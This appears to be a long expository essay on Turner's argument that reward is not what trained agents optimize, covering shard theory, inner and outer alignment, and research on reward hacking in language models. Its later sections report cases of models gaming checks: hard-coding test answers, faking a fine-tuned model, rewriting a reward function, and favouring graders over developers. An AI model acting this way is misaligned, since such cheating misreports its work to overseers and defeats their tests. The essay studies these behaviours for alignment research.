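Turner relies mainly on quotations to support his claim that the field was mistaken. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* defines its subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". A well-known survey describes the agent's task as finding a policy that maximizes long-run reinforcement. Both can describe the problem a learning algorithm is meant to solve without implying anything about the trained policy's goals. A third quotation, about animals learning to choose actions in order to obtain rewards, is closer to a claim about motives.

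Turner also offers himself as evidence, writing that he did his PhD on reinforcement learning theory and still believed that reward is what agents optimize. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, partly confirms this. It describes reinforcement learning algorithms as useful insofar as they can train an agent "to capably optimize its specified formal objective", though that phrase could mean only that the agent scores well. It also predicts that more capable trained agents will seek power as a consequence. In a review of the essay, a reader named Olli Järviniemi wrote that he had made the mistake himself, meaning that he had treated reward-seeking as true by definition. He later withdrew the review and then restored it, adding that he considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely.

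In a later comment on his essay, Turner recalls an alignment workshop where Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, showed a slide that Turner took to mean that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize reward. Bengio was incredulous when Turner questioned this, and he disagreed with the essay when Turner sent it to him. Another commenter suggested that Bengio might have been talking about what training searches for, while Turner was talking about what the trained policy tries to do. Turner replied that Bengio clearly meant trained policies in situations outside their training, though Bengio later seemed to back down in a way that didn't match his slides.

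This is one participant's recollection of a disagreement. Turner also reports that the next slide cited the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, which gives an argument with stated assumptions. If Bengio relied on that argument, he did not think agents want reward by definition, although he may have presented the conclusion more confidently than the assumptions allow.

Others have objected that, before 2022, alignment researchers had already widely discussed agents that learn the wrong goal. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues was about trained models whose objective differs from the base objective, and the CoinRun experiments appeared in 2021. Turner acknowledges some of this in his footnotes, where he mentions researchers who had already understood the point and an earlier post, *Utility ≠ Reward*, which observed that an agent optimized by reward does not necessarily optimize for reward.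 Turner says he goes further by denying that reward encodes a goal at all.

He has also complained that people who accept in general that a model can learn the wrong goal still reason elsewhere as if it would maximize reward. Some of them may well do this, but quotations about what reinforcement learning maximizes can't show it, because the same sentence can describe either the training or the trained agent. A forecast of wireheading would be better evidence if the person making it gave no reason except that the agent was trained by reward.

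## The argument that a loss function need not state the goal it produces

If reward works by changing a network, designers may not need a reward function that states what they want. They could use whatever rewards are most likely to give the network good motives, even if an agent that maximized those rewards would do something terrible. Turner argued for this in December 2022 in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He was criticizing the plan to write a loss function that captures what people want and then train a model to pursue nothing else.

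### Shard theory

Turner's argument draws on shard theory, which he and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 to explain how learning produces values. They define a value as an influence on decisions that past reinforcement built up and that is active only in some contexts. They also call these influences shards, because "value" is an odd word for some of them. Many people have a donut shard, for example, but few would list donuts among their values.

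Their main example is a baby who tastes juice. The sweetness sets off a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever led to the juice, such as grabbing at the pouch. Later the baby learns to crawl to a pouch and to guess where one might be. Together these tendencies make up a juice shard, which influences the baby's behavior mainly when juice is near or on the baby's mind.

According to Lawrence Chan's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), posted under the name LawrenceC, shards "bid" for plans by pushing a planner towards options that served them in the past. For example, the juice shard might bring up a memory of juice just as the baby is deciding what to do. Most shards do no planning themselves, unlike the parts in theories that treat a mind as a committee of small agents, each with its own goal.

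### Three claims against the plan

Turner's essay makes three main claims:

1. Robust grading is unnecessary and very hard. Robust grading means an evaluation that stays correct even when a capable agent searches for inputs that fool it.
2. A loss function is a tool for changing a model, and it need not describe the desired result.
3. Complete inner alignment is unnecessary and unnatural. An agent can be safe without caring only about its training objective, and learning doesn't seem to produce agents that do.

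He directed these claims at some definitions of inner and outer alignment more than others. The version in which a reward merely "describes" gold coins seemed to him compatible with some shard-theory accounts.

### Diamonds and evaluations of diamonds

Suppose designers want a machine that makes diamonds. They build a planner that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield, and they succeed in making the planner care about the grade. One plan would yield 1,000 diamonds and get a grade of 1,000. Another would yield none, but its wording makes the grader wrongly predict a million. The planner will choose the second plan because it cares about grades. A planner that cared about diamonds would reject that plan if it saw that the plan would yield none.

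Turner compares the design to building a mind that only wants to make toasters, then arranging the world so that it can make them only by making diamonds. He is 95 percent confident that graders for real tasks will always have inputs that fool them, because there are so many possible plans, the planner may be far smarter than the grader, and real tasks lack an exact test of success. The design also wastes effort, since one part of the machine works to fool another part that is working to prevent it.

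He adds that nobody has found a grading rule that a very capable planner could safely maximize, even for simple goals like making diamonds or copying one strawberry and then stopping. He takes this as a sign that the main obstacle is robust grading, since the strawberry task should have been easier if the only problem were the complexity of human values. These failures are evidence against the method, but he recognizes that they don't show whether shaping a network's motives through training is any easier.

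*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) gives MuZero, a game-playing program, as an example of an existing system that seems to search for actions with high predicted value. A reader answered that MuZero uses its evaluator as a tool, while its "thoughts" concern things like the opponent's queen. But a search that picks the highest-scoring plan from enough candidates will find the evaluator's mistakes, whatever those "thoughts" concern. Turner's claim is therefore easiest to defend for agents that don't search very widely, or that can detect when a high score comes from an error.

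The grader's task is easier if, as Christiano clarified, reward only has to track value on states the system can reach, rather than for every imaginable plan. But for a very capable agent, those states may include rooms with fake displays.

The alternative also needs some correct grading. One reader pointed out that if the trainers reward an AI for cubic zirconium by mistake, or fail to reward it for a diamond they can't see, they change what it learns to value. Turner replied by asking which situations they would have to grade correctly. In his essay, he puts most weight on the early and middle parts of training, because a superintelligent AI could set its own learning rate to zero and make later rewards irrelevant. His approach therefore requires adequate rewards during a limited period rather than correct rewards everywhere, but nobody has said how good the rewards must be.

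### Rewarding steps towards the goal

A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat makes the dog more likely to lift its paws again, and she can then reward only higher lifts until it stands. The early treats work well as a way of changing the dog, even though they would be wrong as a statement of her goal. Turner likewise compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

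If an agent is rewarded for a step toward a goal, maximizing the reward can mean repeating the step and never reaching the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with an agent that moves between three states. Suppose the agent waits an average of 1,000 turns in an ordinary state, gets −1 for one turn of preparation and 100 for one turn at the goal, and then starts again. It earns an average of 99 every 1,002 turns, or about 0.1 per turn. If the designers encourage preparation by changing its reward from −1 to 5, an agent that repeats the cycle still gets about 0.1 per turn, but one that stays in preparation forever gets 5 per turn under the new rewards while losing 1 per turn under the true ones.

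The dog trainer avoids this outcome by stopping the treats for lifted paws, whereas a fixed reward function keeps rewarding them. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can mistake means for ends in this way, because people prefer some steps for what they lead to. Their result concerns policies that maximize the mistaken reward, so it doesn't contradict Turner, who doubts that training produces such policies, but it shows how much depends on whether that doubt is justified.

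*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* reports a related reason Hubinger gives for preferring rewards that do express the goal. Even if no agent ever reaches the maximum reward, a better-aligned reward function should suffer less from Goodhart's law as systems become more capable. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to track once someone optimizes hard for it.

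Turner accepts that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good actions and penalize bad ones, but he rejects the further requirement that the reward be safe to maximize. He asks what would happen if people rewarded an AI whenever it made them smile. An agent that maximized smiles might do monstrous things to get them, but he thinks it is far from clear that this training would produce such an agent instead of one that cares about people. A reader agreed that losses don't directly set an agent's goal, but thought this made alignment harder, since designers would have even less control over the result. Turner calls the link between rewards and what a network comes to care about the main unsolved problem, so designers who accept his argument still need a theory of training that they don't have.

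### One goal or many

Turner asks why the finished system in Christiano's two-step plan should have only one objective. An AI that cares strongly about both people and paperclips would look for plans that protect people and also make paperclips, as a shopper who likes apples and bananas can buy both on one trip and pay for the fuel once. If this is right, designers don't need every one of an AI's values to match human values.

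The shopping example works because apples and bananas hardly compete. If the AI wanted to build paperclip factories on all the farmland, a single plan would not serve both values. Turner concedes that an AI might care about people too weakly to benefit them, and that having many values makes complete success harder. He is 80 percent confident that it is very hard to train an agent whose motives settle into maximizing one simple quantity, such as diamonds.

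### The argument from human values

Turner's main evidence comes from people. He treats a person as a system trained by the brain's reward circuitry, which is a different analogy from the one with evolution. If people were inner aligned to their reward circuitry, they would act to activate it as much as possible. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends does not seem to be doing that.

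Turner contrasts the soldier with a woman whose doctors implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations, and she spent whole days pressing the button, neglecting her family and hygiene and developing an open sore on the finger she used. Turner uses her as an example of someone who does optimize for reward fairly well. He concludes that, in the language of inner and outer alignment, love of friends and family is an inner alignment failure, and that such failures are the only process known to have produced human values. He adds in a footnote that he no longer thinks in these terms and uses them only to communicate.

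The soldier's motives are hard to establish from his behaviour. Reward spreads from pleasant events to whatever predicts them, as Turner acknowledges. After he and his girlfriend played a video game about a goose, he found it rewarding just to think about geese. People therefore often find the things they value rewarding, and an observer can't easily tell whether someone protects friends for their sake or because the thought of protecting them has become rewarding.

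### How much is one bit?

Turner guesses that the human case provides "around a bit or so" of evidence against inner and outer alignment. One bit means that the observation is twice as probable if one hypothesis is true as it is if the other is. He compares F, the hypothesis that inner alignment failures are a suitable way to give an AI human-compatible values, with I, the hypothesis that inner alignment is a good and feasible way:

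bits = log₂ [P(human case | F) / P(human case | I)]

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.45, the ratio is 2 and the evidence is one bit. Someone who gave odds of 4 to 1 in favour of I, or 80 percent, should then lower them to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. This is a moderate change, much smaller than the one needed to justify the essay's advice to abandon the framework.

People share much the same kind of brain, so the evidence Turner describes as repeated "billions and billions of times over" is closer to one trial than to billions. His estimate of one bit seems to allow for this, but it may still be too high. No engineer tried to align people with their reward circuitry, and evolution would have favored such alignment only if it helped them reproduce. We might therefore expect the human case to look much as it does even if inner alignment works well for engineers. If the human outcome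 has a probability of 0.9 when inner alignment works poorly and 0.8 when it works well, the evidence comes to only 0.17 bits.

The argument also depends on people learning most of their values during their lives. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist whose critique Chan cites, argues that the high heritability of many values contradicts shard theory. Heritability is the share of variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences, so a heritable value need not be present at birth. For example, a child whose genes make sweetness more rewarding might learn a stronger liking for juice. Pope said on a June 2023 episode of AXRP that the genome specifies the structure of the brain's cortices at birth, but that this specification contains little information about behaviour.

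Even if values are learned, as shard theorists claim, their content may depend heavily on what evolution built in. Steven Byrnes commented on Chan's post that disgust combines an innate reaction with a learned idea of what is disgusting and a learned link between the two. The brainstem also receives tastes and smells directly, so a person can feel disgust without having learned to. Byrnes more or less accepts that only rewards, learning rules and a few reactions are built in. An engineer who copied the learning without those rewards and reactions might get very different values.

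Brains may also learn too differently from artificial networks for the comparison to help. Pope argued on AXRP, though, that both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement. He therefore wants to copy the process behind human values. He compared this to copying a painting by hand, which may reproduce its texture or smell even if the painter doesn't know that they matter. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that a camera gives much finer control over measurable features, and Pope agreed that the analogy fails on that point.

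Pope has tentatively guessed that human learning supplies 60 percent of the evidence about how training criteria relate to the resulting goals. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* reports this figure and predicts that theory and targeted experiments on networks will become considerably more important. That prediction seems right, because researchers can retrain a network with one reward changed but can't do the same with a child.

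### Newtonian and quantum mechanics

Shah has offered a compromise between the two views of training. According to Turner, Shah compares the view that training optimizes a network to get high reward to Newtonian mechanics, and the view that each reward or loss changes the network a little to quantum mechanics. The second is more accurate but harder to use. Chan gives the comparison with general relativity instead of quantum mechanics, and considers the reward-optimizing view a decent first approximation that is useful in most situations.

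The comparison with Newton's laws is fair to both sides in a game like chess. It works less well elsewhere, because physicists know when Newton's laws fail and can calculate roughly how large the error will be. Nobody can do this for the claim that a trained agent will pursue reward. Turner complains that many researchers don't treat that claim as a shortcut, and think the more accurate description is peculiar to shard theory. According to Turner, Shah advises them to be sharply aware that their abstraction leaks.

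In the comments on Chan's post, Turner gives an example where it would fail even during training. A program playing the strategy game StarCraft could get a reward of a million through a glitch, but only by performing 300 precise actions in a row. Even with just two options at each step, a program choosing at random would find the sequence about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts. The best possible policy uses the glitch, but no realistic training run would find it.

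Turner's forecasts in that discussion were more moderate than his slogans. He gave about a 2 to 5 percent chance that agents end up making decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, and about a 60 percent chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. Chan thought reward-seeking was quite likely but far from inevitable.

### Soares on the diamond proposal

Turner described how one might train an AI to make diamonds, to try to show that his approach could work without robust grading. The trainers would first make sure that the AI had a concept of a diamond. They would then reward it for getting diamonds in varied situations, so that a diamond shard would grow and influence its plans.

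Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that an AI rewarded only for diamonds would never learn to think well enough to become very intelligent. If the trainers added tasks that require thinking, they would also reward other interests, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected the AI to pick up similar but wrong goals, such as an attraction to glittering things or to being near diamonds, which has little to do with making more of them.

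His most serious objection is that an AI with a strong diamond shard and several others might, when it reflects on its own motives, resolve its conflicts in favour of something that isn't diamonds. Similarly, people often care more about someone in front of them than about distant strangers, and a person who notices this could decide to care more about strangers or less about the person nearby. The strength of each feeling beforehand doesn't determine which they will choose.

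Soares also objected that Turner had changed the problem. Researchers originally posed it to learn how to aim a mind at one exact target, and building an AI that makes some diamonds while pursuing other things would not show them how. Turner could accept this, since he doubts that building such single-minded agents is a sensible goal. The objection about reflection is harder for him to set aside, because his case for many values requires that concern for people survive alongside the other values.

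### What "shard", "value" and "chisel" assume

Shard theory's terms also carry assumptions. "Shard" suggests that a network has separable, lasting parts. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) treats shards as cached behaviours, which a network stores instead of working out each time, but finds it puzzling that behaviour should split into shards at all. Describing a policy as a set of parts is weak evidence that the network has those parts, because one can describe any policy this way, including one that maximizes a single quantity.

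*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a version that researchers could check. Each active shard adds something to the scores of possible actions, and the network turns the totals into probabilities. Suppose that seeing a diamond raises a robot's log-odds of turning left by 2, and seeing a charging point raises them by 1. If two independent shards produce these effects, seeing both objects should raise the log-odds by 3. If the robot turns left only when both are present, the influences are not independent in this sense.

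The same post identifies a problem with its definition of a shard as a set of computations that were useful for getting reward in the past. An agent may do something useless just before a rewarded action, and training may strengthen both. The useless habit then influences decisions without belonging to a shard, so an agent can't consist entirely of shards.

Shards may not last, either. Shard theorists expect shards that plan ahead to gain control by steering the agent away from situations that would activate competing shards. In a toy model from Chan, the agent follows each shard with a probability that depends on the shard's score. Two shards that both score 0 each guide the agent half the time. If training raises the planning shard's score to 5 and leaves the other at 0, the other guides the agent less than 1 percent of the time. Shard theory thus predicts that some agents will become more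 like single-minded optimizers, the picture of agents it was meant to replace.

The word "value" causes a different problem. Turner defines a value as any learned influence on decisions, so an AI will almost trivially have many. But his claim that an AI that values people will protect them relies on the ordinary meaning, in which a value guides someone even in unfamiliar circumstances. Filan made a similar point on AXRP when he observed that people often think of a plan only because it is easy or familiar. Pope answered that values differ from other habits of thought mainly in that we endorse them on reflection and other people approve of them. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't identify a distinct kind of structure inside a network.

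"Chisel" suggests a tool that cuts exactly where the sculptor strikes, but an update to shared parameters can also alter other behaviours. Turner's December essay also says that rewarding an agent for putting away trash will reinforce the computations that produced the action, although he had withdrawn this as a general claim about such methods a month earlier. This may well happen in many networks, but it is a hypothesis about credit assignment (how training determines what changes), and the formula alone doesn't establish it.

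### Which claims researchers can test

Much of Turner's case doesn't depend on the existence of shards. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* lists separately the claims that training as a whole determines an agent's behaviour and that rewards are tools for changing that behaviour. Both could be true of a network with no separable parts. The claims about shards are more speculative, and Chan found in 2022 that shard theory had neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for finding one. Chan's nine theses vary widely in how testable they are.

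| Thesis | Possible test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents consist of shards | Look for parts that act in some contexts and can be altered separately | Some from a maze-solving network, according to Turner |
| Shards concern things in the agent's model of the world | Change a sensation but not what it represents | Mixed in people, who can learn to want something without a concept of it |
| Shards bid for plans | None until someone specifies what a bid is | Little |
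| Reward is a poor model of an agent's goal | Separate reward from what accompanied it in training | CoinRun is one clear case |
| Shards that plan will take control | Track their influence during training | Addiction and failed diets suggest that control is incomplete in people |
| Values depend on the order of training but not much on the type of network | Vary each while keeping the other fixed | Some support for the first part, and some evidence against the second |
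| Trainers can reliably shape values through rewards | Predict the values before training | Not shown |
| Goal misgeneralization is not a separate problem | None directly, since this is partly advice on how to divide the work | Depends on the thesis about shaping values |
| The theory describes people well | Compare it with psychology and neuroscience | Partial |

Chan's evidence about network types comes from networks that learned to add numbers in a cycle, like hours on a clock, by combining repeating waves. One-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler type with a similar number of parameters used up to 50. The transformers' frequencies also seemed to vary with their random starting parameters, even though the training data were the same. These results count against the idea that the type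 of network hardly matters. They also suggest that shaping values reliably may be difficult, though frequencies in an addition task are very different from values.

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* checks the theses against research on people. The role the theses give to context fits well with what is known about conditioning. In a 2016 experiment, people searching for circles of a given colour became quicker at finding the colours that had earned them money. But people also learn by imitation and instruction, and the post argues that most of the concepts behind their long-term plans probably come from others. It adds that a dog given the same experiences as a person would still have very different values, which is another reason to think the learner's structure matters.

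By March 2026, researchers could also read the written reasoning of language models. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant thought shard theory described current models fairly well, but expected more intelligent and reflective ones to become maximizers or start treating reward as their goal. Another was unsure whether the theory was meant to apply after planning shards had taken control. These are opinions, and nobody in the discussion reported an experiment that would decide between them.

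In December 2022, Turner wrote that he would become more pessimistic if, after about a year, he had no experimentally confirmed insights that depended on seeing loss as a chisel. He later said he had found evidence of several context-dependent shards in a network trained to find cheese in mazes. The network reached the cheese in about 69 percent of the test mazes. A critic predicted that Dreamer, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, would find the cheese more often after the same training, and offered to bet on it. If the critic is right, the network's divided behaviour may come more from the algorithm that trained it than from anything general about how agents acquire values.

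## What trained models show about the role of reward

Language models often cheat on tasks. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may copy the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem. Researchers usually call this "reward hacking", and by 2025 people were asking Turner whether it had refuted his claim that trained agents don't optimize for reward. Such cheating doesn't by itself refute the claim, though the name makes it sound as if it does. The model might be seeking reward, trying to make the tests pass, or repeating a trick that training made more likely, and its code could look the same in all three cases.

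### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Turner traces the confusion to a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and his co-authors that covers two kinds of behaviour. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. In specification gaming, a system meets the literal terms of a task or test while defeating its purpose. Turner's 2022 prediction was about reward optimization, and he considers the cheating of current language models almost purely specification gaming.

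The first formal definition doesn't mention motives at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. One is the proxy that the designers use, and the other is the true reward, which expresses what they want. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

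J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for someone who cares equally about all three. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning only the other two rooms (1 versus 0), but a lower true reward (1 versus 2). This reversal makes the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

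If a robot sometimes acts at random, the proxy and the true reward can still rank its policies differently. If it cleans the attic and kitchen every day, it averages 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. If it cleans the attic and bedroom on 60 percent of days and does nothing on the others, it averages 1.2 under both. The second policy therefore scores higher under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when every policy that involves chance is allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same score.

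This definition can apply before anyone has trained a robot. It assumes that a true reward function exists, but not that any agent wants anything. It also treats tampering with the reward signal as a special case of hacking, and Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering and other hacking "somewhat imprecise". So a case of reward hacking in their sense is not by itself evidence about what the agent wants.

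Recent writers mostly use "reward hacking" to describe the behaviour of trained models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) applies the term to any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't what people intended. Training reinforces behaviour that does well on measures such as user ratings, benchmark scores and passed tests, and Rogero argues that reward hacking happens because these measures only partly capture what people want.

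*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post from March 2026, distinguishes two phenomena that the term is used for. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", a model earns high reward during training through behaviour that its developers would have preferred not to reward. Diagnosing this requires knowing what the training rewarded. "Task gaming" means cheating at a task described to the model, and it is visible from behaviour alone.

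Exploiting a faulty reward and task gaming can each occur without the other. A model that flatters users because people or programs rewarded flattery in training has exploited a faulty reward, but it hasn't cheated at a task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview changed the script to copy the original model and add random noise, so that the copy would look fine-tuned. This is task gaming, but we can't tell from it whether training had ever rewarded such a trick. Accurate rewards might have taught the model to persist, which might then have led it to cheat.

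The post recommends using "reward hacking" only for the exploitation of faulty rewards. It acknowledges that if a model cared about reward itself, exploiting faulty rewards and cheating at tasks would be nearly the same thing, because getting reward would be the task. But its author had seen no such model by March 2026, and warns that using one name for both falsely assumes that current models care about reward itself.

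### Three explanations for the same cheating

A model that seeks reward tries to get a high reward from the process that trains or scores it. A model that seeks to pass the task as graded tries to make the visible check pass. It might rewrite a failing test but ignore the memory cell where the training program stores the reward. A model with reinforced habits may pursue neither goal. It might add a line to skip a difficult test whenever it encounters one, because that worked in training.

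| Observation | Model seeks reward | Model seeks to pass the task as graded | Model has reinforced habits | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It copies expected answers into its code on familiar tasks | Expected | Expected | Expected | Nothing |
| Its written reasoning mentions reward or tests | Expected | Expected | Possible | Very little |
| It finds a new loophole in an unfamiliar task | Expected | Expected | Only if an old trick carries over | Habits from the other two |
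| It changes its behaviour when it comes to believe that the grader wants something else | Expected | Expected | Not expected, unless following graders is the habit | Habits from the other two |
| It chooses reward without the task over the task without reward | Expected | Not expected | Not expected, unless training reinforced that choice | Reward-seeking from the other two |
| Training on the same outputs with a different prompt gives it different behaviour | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Expected | Accounts of training more than motives |

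Most reports of cheating belong in the top two rows. Turner points out that when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X," it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, wanting reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake. Different explanations can also fit the same model in different settings.

### Turner's reassessment

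In December 2025 Turner went back over his essay and sorted it into three claims, one more than he had marked out in 2022:

1. Reward is not by definition what a trained agent optimizes for.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals.
3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize their reward signal.

Turner stands by the first two and says that the evidence so far supports the third. His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment designed to lead the company's model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02 percent. He acknowledges that the experiment tests only for tampering. A model could also choose actions because they bring high reward without ever touching the reward function, and he knows of no reliable test for that.

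He had nearly conceded the third claim. Seeing how often models engaged in "reward hacking", he drafted a post admitting that part of his prediction had been wrong. Then he remembered that the essay had not been about specification gaming. He thinks that if people had said that models often game specifications, he would not have taken this as strong evidence against his prediction. This is one person's account of his own thinking, but it is hard to explain as wishful thinking, because the term "reward hacking" led him away from a view he had defended for years.

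Turner also considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models are trained on text that says clever AIs always chase reward, and they may come to behave that way. He now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He has also dropped his argument that an agent would learn to care about other things before it understood reward, because language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

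He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer. He would consider himself wrong if someone published a credible result in which a model, across varied tasks, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 percent of the time. The preference would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations to maximize reward, and the model would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. He also makes a prediction about whether this would still happen if the model had never read about AI, or if other evidence showed that it wasn't just imitating stories about AI.

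One reader replied that models like OpenAI's o3 seem to aim to "solve the task", where solving it means something closer to earning reward than to doing what people intend. Such a model may tamper with test code because it treats a passed test as a solution. The reader didn't think o3 would seize its reward circuit if it could, but feared that a stronger version of this tendency could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward optimization. Turner's prediction could therefore be correct and still offer little reassurance about safety.

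Another reader described a model that was supposed to reduce a program's running time but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. The model tampered with its reward if the timer is part of the reward function, but gamed the specification if the timer only supplies an input to that function, as a camera might. A third participant preferred the second reading but agreed that borderline cases exist. The model's behavior is the same under either reading, so a count of "tampering" depends partly on where researchers draw the boundary of the reward function.

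### Training only on honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025) tested the common assumption that a model cheats because training rewarded similar cheating, by checking whether cheating can increase even when every training example ends in an honest answer. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to add a special case to its code for the wrong one. A prompt told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it did so in 28 percent of its responses.

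The experimenters then kept only honest solutions. They sampled ten responses per problem, filtered out cheats with another language model, and found two or three more by hand, which left 146 examples. They removed the instruction to pass the tests and trained the model on the honest responses, including the written reasoning. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before training. A model trained on the same responses with the instruction left in place cheated less often than before.

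The reasoning offers a likely explanation. Half of the honest responses mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noticed that one was wrong. The logarithm of a response's probability has two parts:

log π(reasoning, answer | prompt) = log π(reasoning | prompt) + log π(answer | prompt, reasoning)

Training makes the model think about tests more often without being asked, and makes it more likely to answer honestly after such thoughts. Cheating can still increase overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model at first thinks about the tests 10 percent of the time and cheats in 60 percent of those cases, for a total of 6 percent. If training raises the first figure to 50 percent and lowers the second to 30 percent, the model cheats 15 percent of the time.

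The first effect would be small in a model that already thinks about the tests nearly every time. This fits the results from other models trained on GPT-4o-mini's responses. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates at the start, cheated less. For every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

The experimenters claimed that this training on honest answers produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating answers. One reader found the comparison misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction to pass the tests, so a model trained that way might learn to cheat only when asked. The experiment covered only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the experimenters say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

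Turner, who had suggested the idea, called the result a win for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The result does favour that view over the idea that correct rewards guarantee good motives. But the experiment trained the model to reproduce chosen responses instead of using reinforcement learning. This pushes the parameters in the same direction as a REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for each honest response, except that the prompt had changed.

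A reader also distinguished between strengthening a written line of reasoning and strengthening the hidden computation that produced it. The experiment supports the claim that training strengthens the written reasoning. It leaves the effect on the hidden computation uncertain, because an update might lead the model to produce the same words through a different, easier computation. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help show how much the written words matter, and the experimenters agreed that this would be valuable.

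### What training tells a model about cheating

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its production training environments also became misaligned in other ways, behaving badly on prompts unlike those used in training. One way they cheated was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that it passes any comparison with the correct result. The models became less misaligned when the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, a technique called "inoculation prompting".

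*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar experiment. Misalignment rose at about the point in training when models began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. When prompts described cheating as aligned behaviour, models that cheated had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never cheated. The effect of rewarding cheating therefore depended on how the prompt described it.

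This result is hard to explain if reward alone determines a model's goals. It fits Turner's view of reward as something that changes a network in a particular context, but it doesn't show what goals the models had. A model that cheats without permission might learn to put its score above people's wishes, or it might learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. A prompt that permits cheating could prevent either lesson, because the model is then following instructions when it cheats.

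*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to give a model the same message through training documents, written as if cheating were compatible with alignment. The model came to express this belief, even under hostile questioning and in debate, and described its own cheating more favourably, but the documents did not protect it from broader misalignment. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

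Learning to cheat doesn't always have these effects, either. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* reports on a model that took misaligned actions but showed no sign of a villainous persona in its reasoning as it did so. The model also gave no misaligned responses on a subset of the evaluations from Anthropic's study. This limited result doesn't rule out misalignment elsewhere, but it is evidence against the idea that reward hacking automatically causes broad misalignment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* adds that inoculation prompting can itself lead to undesirable generalization.

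### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that tries to do what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader and the developers favor the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of invented articles, papers and textbook passages about what different parties want. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the developers prefer the opposite, while in the other set these preferences are reversed.

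If f is the coding style, ¬f its opposite, G the grader and D the developers, they measure

grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate_f(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Here rate_f is how often the model writes in style f. Reading about f might make any model use it more, but both copies read about both styles, so this effect should mostly cancel out. A positive gap means the model followed the grader, and a negative gap means it followed the developers.

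The researchers put the beliefs into documents because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one such case, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it would have looked loyal to users while aiming for a high score.

They applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. As a control, they included an invented European Union regulation among the authorities. Over 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the growth was specific to graders and did not reflect a general willingness to obey.

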